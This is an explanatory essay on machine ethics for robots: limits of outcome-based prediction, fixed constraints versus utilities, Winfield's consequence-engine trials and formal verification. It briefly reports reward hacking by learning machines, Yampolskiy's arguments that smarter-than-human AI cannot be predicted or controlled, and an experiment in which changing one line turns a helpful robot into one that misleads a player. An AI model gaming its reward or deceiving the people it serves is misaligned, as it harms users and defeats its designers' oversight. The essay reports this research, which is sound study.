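More computing power does not help when the information needed for a prediction is missing. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every second, an error of one centimetre becomes more than ten metres after ten seconds. Measuring ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 3.3 seconds.

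The cluelessness argument, associated with a 2000 paper by James Lenman, is a broader objection to consequentialism based on such limits. Suppose the hole robot collides with a pedestrian and delays them by a minute. The delay may change whom the pedestrian meets, which children are later born and what all their descendants do. These effects could matter far more than a bruise or a broken leg, and nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad on balance. If the rightness of the collision depends on all these effects, nobody knows whether it was right.

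A common reply is that such effects cancel out in expectation. The comparison between actions a and b has two parts:

EU(a) − EU(b) = N + E(D)

Here N is the expected difference in the effects that the machine can foresee, and E(D) is the expected difference in those it cannot. For every story in which the delay leads to a catastrophe, there is an equally credible story in which it prevents one. If these possibilities balance, E(D) is zero and the machine can choose using N alone, however large the distant effects turn out to be. This reply defends the decision procedure, but we can't use it to determine whether the action was right by its actual consequences.

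Ignoring distant effects also works only when there is no reason to expect them to be mostly good or mostly bad. A care robot that fetches everything for an elderly person prevents falls today but may weaken the person's legs over several months. That harm is uncertain, but there is reason to expect it. A robot that predicts only twenty minutes ahead gives it a value of zero, so its designers would have to estimate the effect separately or justify ignoring it.

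Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe what any agent with limited resources has to leave out. The ideal value of a course of action, in their model, adds up the welfare U at every future step t, with later steps counting for less:

Ideal value = Σ γᵗ × U(t), for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A limited agent uses the same sum but stops at a horizon H. If U always lies between −1 and 1, the part beyond the horizon cannot exceed γᴴ⁺¹ / (1 − γ) in size. With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of 50 steps, that is less than 0.05, because later outcomes get so little weight. If each step lasts half a second, a death 25 seconds from now counts for only about 0.5% as much as a death now. Raising γ to 0.99 gives the later death more weight, but the part beyond the same horizon could then be as large as 60. Discounting makes the distant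 future manageable by treating it as unimportant, which is a moral choice.

Kanwal and colleagues weigh this depth against breadth, which they define as the number of entities an agent represents plus the number of direct influences among them. One person has a breadth of 1, while five people who all influence one another have a breadth of 25. An agent with a fixed amount of computation can look further ahead only by representing less, for example by modeling several people as one group. It must then treat everyone in the group identically, so a robot that represents a corridor full of patients as "pedestrians" cannot give extra room to the one with a walking frame.

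### Predicting a goal and predicting a move

People who share a space with an outcome-based machine also have to predict what it will do, and knowing its goal may not be enough. The makers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew it would try to win. But as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, they could not predict its specific moves, because anyone who could do that would have played as well as it did.

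Vingean uncertainty is the difficulty of predicting what a more intelligent mind will do. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that writers face this problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, contrasts it with the unpredictability of a random number generator. Nobody can foresee the next random number or a strong chess program's next move, but a spectator can be confident that the program will beat an amateur.

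Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even with full knowledge of its final goals. The proof, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats, is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of such a system, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than any person.

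The proof assumes that anyone who can accurately predict a system is as intelligent as the system. But an engineer can predict a program's output by running a copy on the same inputs, even if the engineer could not work out that output unaided. The claim also allows partial prediction, and *On Controllability of AI* accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. For example, even a beginner can often foresee that a chess master will recapture a queen.

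A bystander trying to predict the hole robot faces a smaller version of the problem of predicting a superintelligence. Even if they know that the robot minimises danger, they cannot tell whether it will pass on the left or the right. Knowing the goal is reassuring only if the designer specified it well. Stenseke notes that a learning machine may engage in reward hacking, where it increases its reward in a way that conflicts with what its designers intended. The designers can then correctly predict that the machine will get a high score and still be surprised by how it does so.

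### Why a small change can reverse a choice

An expected utility usually changes smoothly as a probability changes, but the highest-scoring action can change abruptly. With the utilities used earlier for the hole robot, standing still scores −10p and stepping in front of the person scores −8, where p is the probability that the person keeps walking. Standing still scores 0.1 higher than stepping in at p = 0.79 and 0.1 lower at p = 0.81, so a difference of two percentage points, which could easily be sensor noise, determines whether the robot knocks someone over.

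A mistake this close to the threshold makes little difference by the robot's own measure, since the two options are almost equally good. But the options are completely different for a bystander trying to predict the robot, or for the person it hits. A near-tie can therefore make a machine hard to predict without making it much less useful on average. If each score could be wrong by as much as 0.3, the ranking is certain to be correct only when the gap between the scores is larger than 0.6.

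A fixed horizon causes a more serious jump, because the score itself changes abruptly. Suppose the robot looks two seconds ahead and is certain that a person 2.8 metres from the hole will keep walking. At 1.39 metres per second, the person is still two centimetres from the edge when the simulation ends, so the danger of standing still is 0. At 1.41 metres per second, the simulation includes the fall and the danger is 10. The robot stands still in the first case and causes a collision in the second, although the person is heading for the same fall in both.

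Coarse inputs have a similar effect. JEREMY's recommendation flipped when one likelihood rose by one category. A sensor that rounds distances to the nearest metre reports 2.49 metres as 2 and 2.51 metres as 3.

Jumps in a machine's choice become more visible when it keeps recalculating. If two options are exactly tied and independent noise breaks the tie every half second, the robot will switch between them four or five times in five seconds on average. It may then achieve neither goal, as happened to a robot that kept switching between two people it could have rescued.

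Designers can reduce these problems by keeping the domain narrow. A robot with five possible actions instead of 30 can simulate every three-action sequence in about two seconds, at the same 60 simulations a second. Engineers can also work out in advance where its choices change, for example at p = 0.8, and check whether its sensors are accurate enough near those points.

Short horizons save computing time and give errors less time to grow, but they leave out later harms. Frequent recalculation partly makes up for this. In the example with the slower walker, the fall comes within the two-second horizon at the next update, half a second later. Recalculation helps only if the robot can still reach the person in time, so the horizon has to be comfortably longer than the time the robot needs to intervene.

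A designer can reduce wavering with a commitment rule, which lets the robot abandon its current action only when another is better by a set margin. With a margin of 0.5, a robot that is standing still steps in once p rises above 0.85, and a robot that is already stepping in stops only if p falls below 0.75. Estimates that fluctuate between 0.76 and 0.84 no longer change its behaviour. The robot sometimes continues with an option that scores up to 0.5 less than the best one, but a bystander can see what it is doing and has better grounds for expecting it to continue. The robot still reacts if the person clearly stops, whereas one that commits for a fixed time would carry on.

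A machine that pursues every new opportunity can also neglect the job it was given. In a simulated rescue task in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a utilitarian agent saved substantially more victims than an agent with no moral reasoning, but it completed the smallest share of its assigned tasks and took the longest. The study compared moral principles and did not test commitment rules. A robot that sticks more firmly to its assignment would probably finish more of it but rescue fewer of the people it comes across.

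## Duties, guarantees and the case for fixed constraints

Baum and colleagues argued for a filter using the example of a hospital robot that can resuscitate a patient only by stranding itself away from its charger, at a time when later emergencies are likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a resuscitation succeeds nine times out of ten and that the ward expects 1.5 further emergencies while the robot would be stranded.

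| Robot's action | Patient in the room | Later patients | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitate now | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Recharge | 0 | 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 | 1.35 |

With these invented numbers, a robot that maximises the expected number of lives saved leaves the patient in the room. It does so whenever the expected number of later emergencies is above one. Raising the utility of a life makes no difference, because both totals rise in proportion. A designer could count that patient double, but the robot would still leave if the expected number were above two.

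Baum and colleagues' argument against leaving combines a moral judgement, a prediction about trust and a demand for guarantees. On the moral judgement, they claim only that at least some ethicists would agree that the robot should save the life at stake now. Others could answer that the later patients' deaths will be just as real, though out of sight. Baum and colleagues expect even these ethicists to oppose building a robot that would leave, because of the loss of trust. The demand for guarantees, which means forbidding certain actions in advance, does not depend on how anyone reacts when a robot leaves.

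### Counting lost trust as an outcome

A consequentialist can reply that lost trust is a consequence like any other, so a robot that ignores it has miscalculated. Baum and colleagues accept this for a full moral agent, which would take the effects on trust into account. For such an agent, setting the right utilities might be all that machine ethics requires. But they answer that today's robots are not full moral agents and that consequentialism is not common sense.

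In the example, the robot stays in the room only if the loss of trust from leaving would result in more than 0.45 lives lost. Suppose that patients who hear of the departure make 30 fewer calls over the following year, and that 2% of those calls would have been emergencies. At 0.9 lives per missed emergency, 0.54 lives would be lost, so the robot stays. But this loss occurs only if somebody sees the robot leave. If the chance of a witness is 50%, the expected loss falls to 0.27 lives and the robot leaves. It stays only when that chance is above about 83%, so it would resuscitate patients who have visitors and abandon patients who are alone. Anyone who noticed this pattern in the robot's logs would have a new reason to distrust it.

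The consequentialist can add that cost too, but the calculation then covers the robot's general policy, so the robot would have to predict how a whole community will react, over years, to the way it makes decisions. Its designers are better placed to estimate this, and they need to do so only once. If they conclude that people will trust only a robot that always stays, they have a consequentialist reason to give it a fixed rule, as in Hooker's argument for decision procedures in which rules dominate. The consequentialist can therefore keep consequentialism as the criterion of rightness and still support a constraint in the machine.

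This support depends on how people react, which Baum and colleagues did not test. The families of later patients might also lose trust in a robot that was stranded with a flat battery when it was needed.

### Guarantees and known principles

A large utility can work like a guarantee if designers know the limits of what the robot will face. Suppose the expected number of further emergencies on the ward never exceeds five. If every resuscitation has a 90% chance of success, counting the patient in the room six times keeps the robot there, because staying is worth 5.4 and leaving is worth at most 4.5. But if that patient has only a 10% chance, staying is worth 0.6, and the robot leaves for a single later emergency worth 0.9.

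Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, shows how much such a weight depends on the situations it has to cover. In a small simulated world, a robot delivers packages across a river and should rescue people who fall in. An existing algorithm finds the smallest weight on moral rewards that makes the highest-scoring behaviour also the best ethically. When the robot always started from the same state, the weight was 0.53. When it could start from any state, the weight rose to 3.56, because the robot might be one step from completing its delivery and have to turn back for a rescue. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the algorithm had not finished after two hours.

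Alaieri and Vellino also make guarantees central to their argument in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*. They hold that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know which ethical principles it applies and if it applies them deterministically and predictably. They mainly criticize machines that learn, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into making racist remarks, and AlphaGo, a Go program whose mistakes and brilliant moves even its developers found hard to explain.

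An outcome-based rule without learned parts can meet most of this requirement. A hospital can publish the principle "save the most lives in expectation", and the robot will always make the same choice from the same inputs if its designers also fix how it breaks ties. But a patient who does not know how many emergencies the ward expects will find this robot harder to predict than one that always resuscitates, which anyone can predict if it recognises the emergency.

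Alaieri and Vellino do not rule out machines that decide by calculating outcomes. They imagine a machine that solves a complicated trolley problem correctly, but people who cannot follow the calculation judge the machine unethical. An explanation that people understood could earn their trust and might even convince them that the machine judges better than they do. Alaieri and Vellino favour a hybrid design in which fixed rules prevent catastrophic failures and the robot learns and calculates within those rules. They argue from concepts and examples and did not measure trust.

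### Individual rights and competing duties

The hospital robot fails to help one patient, but it does not use that patient as a means of saving the others. Objections based on individual rights apply more directly to a machine that would use one person to save others. Anderson and colleagues abandoned the theory behind JEREMY because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

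Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross makes the duty to avoid harm stronger than the duty to do good, to reflect the intuition that killing one person to save five is wrong. But he leaves other conflicts to intuition, and Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

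They built a program called MedEthEx to supply the missing procedure for one medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An expert scores each action from −2 to 2 for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program then learns from cases in which ethicists agree on the answer. The table gives the score for accepting minus the score for trying again.

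| Refusal in the training case | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept |
| Relief from a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, out of denial | −2 | −2 | 2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0 | −4 | 2 | Try again |

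From these four cases, MedEthEx produced a principle that also covered the other 14 possible cases of the dilemma. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit. The principle gives a short and faithful explanation for each recommendation. The correct answers came from two bioethicists and the team's own ethicist, so the result shows that a program can reproduce their judgement in a narrow domain.

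Anderson and colleagues considered giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, but found this too crude. The table shows why. Let *h* be the combined weight of avoiding harm and doing good, and *a* the weight of autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3*a* > 4*h*, while challenging the refusal of chemotherapy requires *a* < *h*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

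A different scale removes the contradiction. If respecting a fully autonomous refusal scores 10 instead of 2, weights of 1 for avoiding harm, 1 for doing good and 1.5 for autonomy give the ethicists' answer in all four cases. A utility function can therefore imitate these duties, but a designer would already have to know the right answers to choose the scale.

Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, asks whether the usual objections to utilitarianism apply to machines. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a robot rescues a detective who has a 45% chance of survival instead of a girl who has an 11% chance. Rescuing the girl would have had the higher expected utility only if her survival was worth more than about four times his. Grau reads the detective's complaint as an objection to the robot calculating at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a similar worry about people, arguing that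 a man who checks whether morality permits him to save his wife before a stranger has had "one thought too many".

Grau argues that this worry may not apply to robots, because designers need not give them personal attachments that impartial morality would override. But the objection on behalf of the victims remains, because benefits to five people do not compensate a sixth who is sacrificed for them, whether by a person or a robot. Grau therefore rejects utilitarian robots in dealings with humans but would accept utilitarian rules between robots that can feel and have no individual identity.

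Delegating harmful decisions to a machine also complicates the right not to be harmed. That right normally corresponds to someone else's duty not to cause harm, but a machine that cannot understand duties does not have them in the ordinary sense. Its designers and operators do have duties, but they may not have been able to foresee the particular harm. Victims can still receive compensation, because that does not require finding someone to blame.

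A machine may also need stricter limits than a person. A frightened soldier who kills a civilian may have a partial excuse that a weapon selecting its own targets lacks. Constraints that protect potential victims, such as a ban on killing civilians, suit machines because engineers can state them without deciding what a machine intends. The choice between machines and people is hard if the machines would cause less harm but nobody could be held to account for it. Accepting more harm merely so that someone could answer for it would be difficult to defend.

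### Filters and priority orders

In a mixed design, the filter described earlier keeps the robot with a patient who needs resuscitation, and the robot makes its other choices by expected utility. With the invented numbers, the hospital accepts an expected loss of 0.45 lives in exchange for this guarantee.

Constraints can also conflict. Alaieri and Vellino cite ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include keeping promises and not deceiving anyone. A robot that has promised to keep a secret may be unable to obey both.

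Designers can resolve conflicts between requirements by ranking them. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a robot check whether a command is feasible, then safe, then acceptable under legal and ethical norms, and finally efficient. In one example, a nurse robot does not fetch a glass of water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest.

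They do not think one fixed order of safety priorities suits every situation. The user's safety may come first in a medical emergency, while a rescue robot in a collapsed building may have to protect itself so that it can reach survivors. They would also let people override some refusals. For example, a passenger on the way to hospital could force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, but would have to accept liability for it. They have yet to test these proposals.

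### Choosing by arguments under uncertainty

When the hospital robot cannot tell how urgent a request is, it uses weighted arguments instead of the filter. There is one argument for each situation the robot might be in, and its strength is the probability of that situation multiplied by the importance of the principle that applies in it. For each action, the robot adds up the strengths of the arguments for it and the action's expected utility, then picks the action with the highest total.

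Suppose answering an emergency has an importance of 20, not running the battery flat for a minor task has an importance of 5, and the two actions have equal expected utility. If the chance of an emergency is 10%, the argument for answering has a strength of 2 and the argument for recharging has a strength of 4.5, so the robot recharges. It answers only if the chance is above 20%, so a patient whose emergency looked less likely than that would get no help.

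Baum and colleagues concede that this design makes strong guarantees more or less impossible. They prefer it for many settings because a strict filter could reject a far more useful action over a negligible difference in moral support. For autonomous weapons and trading systems, they would let the filter override everything else, even if the machine sometimes stopped because no action was permitted.

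In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) programmed another way of arguing under uncertainty, based on a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of a decision, the program checks whether the decision could be defended in hindsight. For example, someone who gives up an apple for a coin toss that could win a holiday can defend the choice even after losing, because the chance was a good one, while someone who took the apple has no such defence for missing that chance.

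For every possible result of an action, the program starts with the claim that the action was acceptable. A result of a rival action defeats this claim if that result was better according to some principle and the rival action was also the better prospect beforehand. The program selects an action whose claims are all undefeated. If no such action exists, it selects the action whose undefeated claims have the highest total probability.

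Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library system that could recommend a useful book to a student on the night before a test. To do so, the system would have to use other students' borrowing records without their consent. The student has a 54% chance of passing if the system recommends the book and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The other students have a 5% chance of finding out about a recommendation.

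| What the system takes into account | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Withhold |
| Avoiding discovery always comes before passing | Not applicable | Not applicable | Withhold |
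| Passing is worth 1, misuse of data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Withhold |

In the first three tests, the program makes the same choice as a machine that maximises expected utility. In the fourth, the strict order changes how it treats small risks, so it would withhold the book even if the chance of discovery were one in a million. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that such an order could justify giving up a lifetime of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

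In the last test, recommending the book always breaks the data rule, so no claims for recommending it survive. Withholding the book is open to criticism only if the student fails, so claims for withholding it survive with a total probability of 0.3. The data rule would still prevail if the student had just a 1% chance of passing without the book.

The program's comparisons resemble a conversation in which one person criticises a decision and another defends it, so they are well suited to producing contrastive explanations. However, the researchers supplied all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and tested the program on only one main scenario.

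### Learning which reasons come first

Dargasz built an agent that learns its constraints and tested it in the river simulation. A program that stands in for a human judge teaches the agent that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, that a person on a bridge is a reason not to push past them, and that rescue comes first if the two conflict. One neural network steers the agent towards people in the water. Another estimates the risk of pushing someone in, and the agent avoids moves rated too risky unless a rescue takes priority.

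The comparison agent learned to maximise a weighted total of rewards for deliveries and rescues and penalties for pushing people in. Dargasz ran each test 1,000 times.

| Test | Reason-based agent | Reward-maximising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layout used in training | 631 rescues out of 631, 44 pushes | 874 rescues out of 874, no pushes |
| Place where people fall in has moved | 99 rescues out of 396, no pushes | 61 rescues out of 791, 7 pushes |
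| Person blocks the other bridge | 438 pushes | 195 pushes |

In the training layout, all 44 pushes happened while the reason-based agent was heading to a rescue. The reward-maximising agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned to wait where people would fall in, which partly explains why it had more rescues to make. The strict priority was less safe here because the agent could not take into account how little a delay would matter.

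Dargasz defends the priority as reasonable for a judge who does not know how quickly people drown. It also prevents abrupt changes in behaviour for morally trivial reasons. If the chance of drowning at each step rises from 10% to 11%, an outcome-based agent might act differently, but the reason-based agent will not.

The same stability becomes a weakness when the risks change a lot. Dargasz repeatedly placed the reason-based agent in a conflict where each collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone into the water. When the chance of drowning at each step rose from 10% to 30%, the agent's rescues fell from 761 to 413, but it pushed people in about as often (456 and 450 times). Dargasz accepts that such a change arguably should affect the order of priorities, and compares the problem to the charge that strict deontology can lead to catastrophe.

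The changed layouts show that a constraint works only as well as the component that detects violations. When a person blocked a different bridge, the reason-based agent still had its rule against pushing, but its risk network had never been trained on anyone standing there, so the agent pushed people in without detecting any conflict between its duties. The modular design did make some repairs easier. When the place where people fell in moved, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network, while the reward-maximising agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

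Adding a constraint to an already trained agent can also stop it from working. In one layout, the agent first learned to deliver packages by the shortest route, over a bridge that someone was blocking. When Dargasz then switched on the constraint against pushing, the agent kept trying to enter the same bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. After retraining with the constraint on, it used the other bridge and delivered every time.

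Strict moral priorities can make a machine less useful even when nobody is in danger. In another test, a person was in the water but could not drown, and a slightly longer route to them passed the package's delivery point. Both agents took the shortest route to the person and left the package for later.

### Reasons that explain a verdict

A reward-maximising agent can truthfully explain any choice by stating that it had the highest expected reward. Knoks and Slavkovik regard this explanation as uninformative in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026). They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral standards have in common with other standards for action, such as self-interest. The theory distinguishes an overall verdict on an action from the separate reasons that contribute to the verdict.

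Suppose you promised to meet a friend for dinner but must miss it to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you might feel you owe your friend an apology. If a machine records only one total for each action, nobody can recover the outweighed reasons from that total. The reward decomposition described earlier can keep the reasons separate, although Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that reasons are merely numbers that a machine can always add up.

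They also separate the question of why an action was right from the question of why a fact counts as a reason. Someone can explain a rescue by saying that a child was drowning. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept this explanation, even though the utilitarian would justify it by the bad consequences of a death and the Kantian by the child's dignity. A machine could therefore give useful reasons for its choices even if its designers have not settled which moral theory is true.

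The filter gives a short and faithful explanation of the hospital robot's choice: the patient needed resuscitation, and the robot may not leave in an emergency. But because the filter removes recharging before the robot calculates any utilities, the robot has no record of how many more lives recharging would be expected to save. Its designers could have it score the forbidden options too, and record those scores without using them to choose. The hospital could then see that the rule led to an expected loss of 0.45 lives in this case and decide whether to keep the rule, buy a second robot or install a charger in every room.

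## Robot experiments and formal checks

Winfield and colleagues built the hole robot in 2014. Over the next five years, Winfield and other collaborators built more capable versions, modified one to act against its user, and proved statements about how another makes its choices. Few other groups have tried anything similar. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) could name only two other projects that had given physical robots moral principles.

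### Inside the consequence engine

A typical robot controller senses, plans and acts in a loop. The consequence engine runs alongside this loop, and the robot can work normally without it. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) lists the parts of the engine's simulator: a model of the world and its physics, a model of the robot and anyone nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. Because of the copy, the simulated robot should swerve or stop where the real one would.

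Every half second, the engine goes through these steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the current positions and headings of the robot and everyone near it.
2. The engine takes one possible next action and simulates the following ten seconds, including the movements of the others.
3. An evaluator gives the result one danger score for the robot and one for the person.
4. Once the engine has tried every action, it applies its safety and ethics rule and passes the results to the controller, which makes the final selection.

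The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate about 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each.

The robot uses the rule described earlier, considering its own safety only if every action is equally safe for the person. For example, if the person were walking away from the hole, the person's four scores might all be 0, and the robot would stand still or turn left, whichever suited its own goal.

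Once the person's scores differ, the rule ignores the danger to the robot. If a fifth movement reduced the person's score from 4 to 3 by sending the robot into the hole, the rule would select it over the harmless collision. Winfield compares the rule to the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

The physical robots used a more elaborate calculation than the four-action table. The team laid a grid of 30 points over a square metre of floor around the hole and the robot's goal, and treated a move to each point as a possible action. The program scored the points with potential functions, which draw the robot in a certain direction. One function drew it towards its goal. A stronger one drew it towards anyone the simulation showed to be in danger, and was zero when no one was. The program added the functions together and adjusted the total for the dangers it had predicted.

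Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, explain that the designers chose the weights in this sum so that a very bad result for a person would rule out an action. An explanation that quoted only the simple rule would therefore describe the robot's priorities correctly but leave out the sum that determined its action.

### One robot in danger, then two

The team used small mobile robots called e-pucks for both the person and the rescuer. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulator because the rescuer's own computer was not powerful enough. The robot playing the person moved in a straight line at about 7 centimetres a second. It could not detect the hole, but it turned away from nearby obstacles, so the rescuer only had to get in its way without hitting it.

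The rescuer first ran alone, with the hole on the direct route to its goal. It steered around the hole every time. The team then added a stand-in heading for the hole. In every run, the rescuer left its route, made the stand-in turn aside and went on to its own goal. In a typical run, it changed course after four seconds, reached the stand-in less than two seconds later and arrived at its goal after about 15 seconds. Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs they made.

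These rescues succeeded even though the predictions were slightly wrong. The engine calculated each forecast as if the stand-in would keep exactly the same heading and speed, which it did not. But the engine replaced its forecast every half second with a new one based on the latest positions, so the error shrank as the rescuer got closer.

A second stand-in made the problem much harder. The team placed both at the same distance from the hole and pointed them towards it. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

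| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The rescuer had enough time to save at least one stand-in. In the runs where it saved neither, it set off towards one, turned towards the other and kept changing direction until it was too late for both. In one such run, the engine had detected both dangers within 5.7 seconds of the start, and by 10.5 seconds the rescuer could no longer save either stand-in. It then drove to its own goal.

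This happened because the engine started afresh every half second, which had also made the single rescues reliable. It kept no record of its previous choice, so when the two stand-ins were in almost equal danger, the program gave no weight to the rescue already under way.

Small differences also explain the successes, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. If the engine detected danger to one stand-in slightly before the other, the rescuer had already set off towards it, which broke the tie.

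The team could easily have added a rule for choosing between the stand-ins, but left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but called this "just as bad". Such a robot could not respond if the first person stopped and the second kept walking. The commitment rule described earlier, which allows a switch only for a clear improvement, would avoid both extremes, but these trials did not include it. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and keeps to its choice.

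The robot's selection rule has no random element, so it is consistent in Della Foresta's sense. But its makers could not predict before a run whether it would save two stand-ins, one or none. At best, they could have forecast how often it would fail. It failed in 14 of 33 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 59% for the failure rate, and that interval applies only to this arena and these speeds and starting positions.

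The failures also reveal a gap in the argument that stored scores make decisions explainable. At each half second, the robot had a sound reason for its choice, because the stand-in it turned towards was in danger. A log could record all these reasons accurately, and a reader would still find nothing wrong in any single entry, because the fault appears only in the sequence of choices. Winfield's team found it by watching videos of the runs.

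### Reversing the robot's values

The next version used humanoid NAO robots. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) added an "ethical layer" to the robot's controller. The layer simulates each proposed behaviour and combines the predicted results for the robot and the person into a single score. Vanderelst and Winfield chose to implement consequentialist ethics partly because simulation suits it. In four experiments with simple scenarios, the layer enabled the robot to protect a stand-in for the person from harm.

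Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, then showed how easily someone could misuse such a layer. Their experiment imitated a shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. Two areas on the floor served as buttons, only one of them correct. A NAO robot standing in for the player chose a button without knowing which was correct. A second robot, the assistant, knew the correct button and could walk to either one, point to either one or do nothing.

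To predict the result of each option, the assistant worked out from the player's direction of movement which button it was approaching. It assumed that the player would switch to any button it pointed at, and that the two robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. An earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), gives the formula that scored each predicted result:

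q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is a robot's final distance from the incorrect button, in metres. The score is 0.08 if the robot ends up on that button, 0.5 if it is 25 centimetres away and more than 0.99 if it is a metre away. The assistant calculated one score for the player (q_player) and one for itself (q_self). One line of code determined which score counted, and the researchers produced three different robots by changing only that line.

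| Assistant | Score it maximises | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q_player | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the player switches |
| Competitive | q_self | Walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Walks to the correct button and lets the player lose |
| Aggressive | −q_player | Points to the incorrect button, and the player switches | Does nothing |

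The aggressive assistant gained nothing from the player's loss. With the minus sign, sending the player to the incorrect button scored −0.08 and letting the player reach the correct one scored about −1, so the assistant chose the more harmful option.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran each combination three times, and they programmed the stand-in to follow any advice, whereas a person who had lost money on bad advice would probably stop taking it. The main result, which they call "hardly surprising", concerns the structure of the program, so these limitations do little to weaken it. Helping and harming both depend on predicting what someone will do and knowing what they want, so a machine built for one already has most of what it needs for the other.

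Accurate predictions and correct arithmetic therefore provide no protection if someone changes the utilities in any outcome-based rule. All three robots predicted equally well, and each could have explained its choices faithfully. The rule's compact form does help inspectors, because an honest engineer who reads that one line can see which of the three robots it produces.

Robots that follow fixed rules share much of this weakness. The rule "if the player heads for the incorrect button, point to the correct one" becomes harmful when someone swaps "incorrect" and "correct". Vanderelst and Winfield's warning applies to any robot whose conduct depends on a few explicit ethical rules, because an attacker needs to change only a few things.

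The designs differ more in situations that the attacker never considered. A robot with a reversed utility function searches its options for the most harmful one, so it can find ways of doing harm that nobody programmed, whereas a robot with one reversed rule misbehaves only where that rule applies. A separately stored constraint would therefore give a mixed design some protection. For example, the rule "Never point to a button you know to be incorrect" would stop the aggressive assistant from misleading a player who had chosen well, but the assistant would still stay silent when a player chose badly.

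### Checking every case in a model

Trials show what a robot did on particular occasions. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, a form of formal verification, to find out whether the consequence engine always follows its priorities. A model checker is a program that searches every possible run of a model for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds none, the property holds for the model.

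Their model checker could analyse only Java software, so they rebuilt the engine in a simple language of their own that runs on Java. The new engine keeps the actions that are least bad for people, then narrows those to the ones least bad for the robot. The robot takes whichever of these brings it closest to its goal. The second step closes the gap in the 2014 rule, which ignored danger to the robot once a person's safety was at stake.

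A model checker also needs a limited number of possible situations, so the researchers replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step. Two simulated people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person in danger. The researchers proved a weaker property for each person: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that they have fallen in.

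They had not expected this to hold for both people, because the robot should sometimes have had to choose between them. Because of a quirk of the model, the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person whenever both were in danger, so it never had to choose. A further calculation showed that the first person never fell, while the second fell about 72% of the time.

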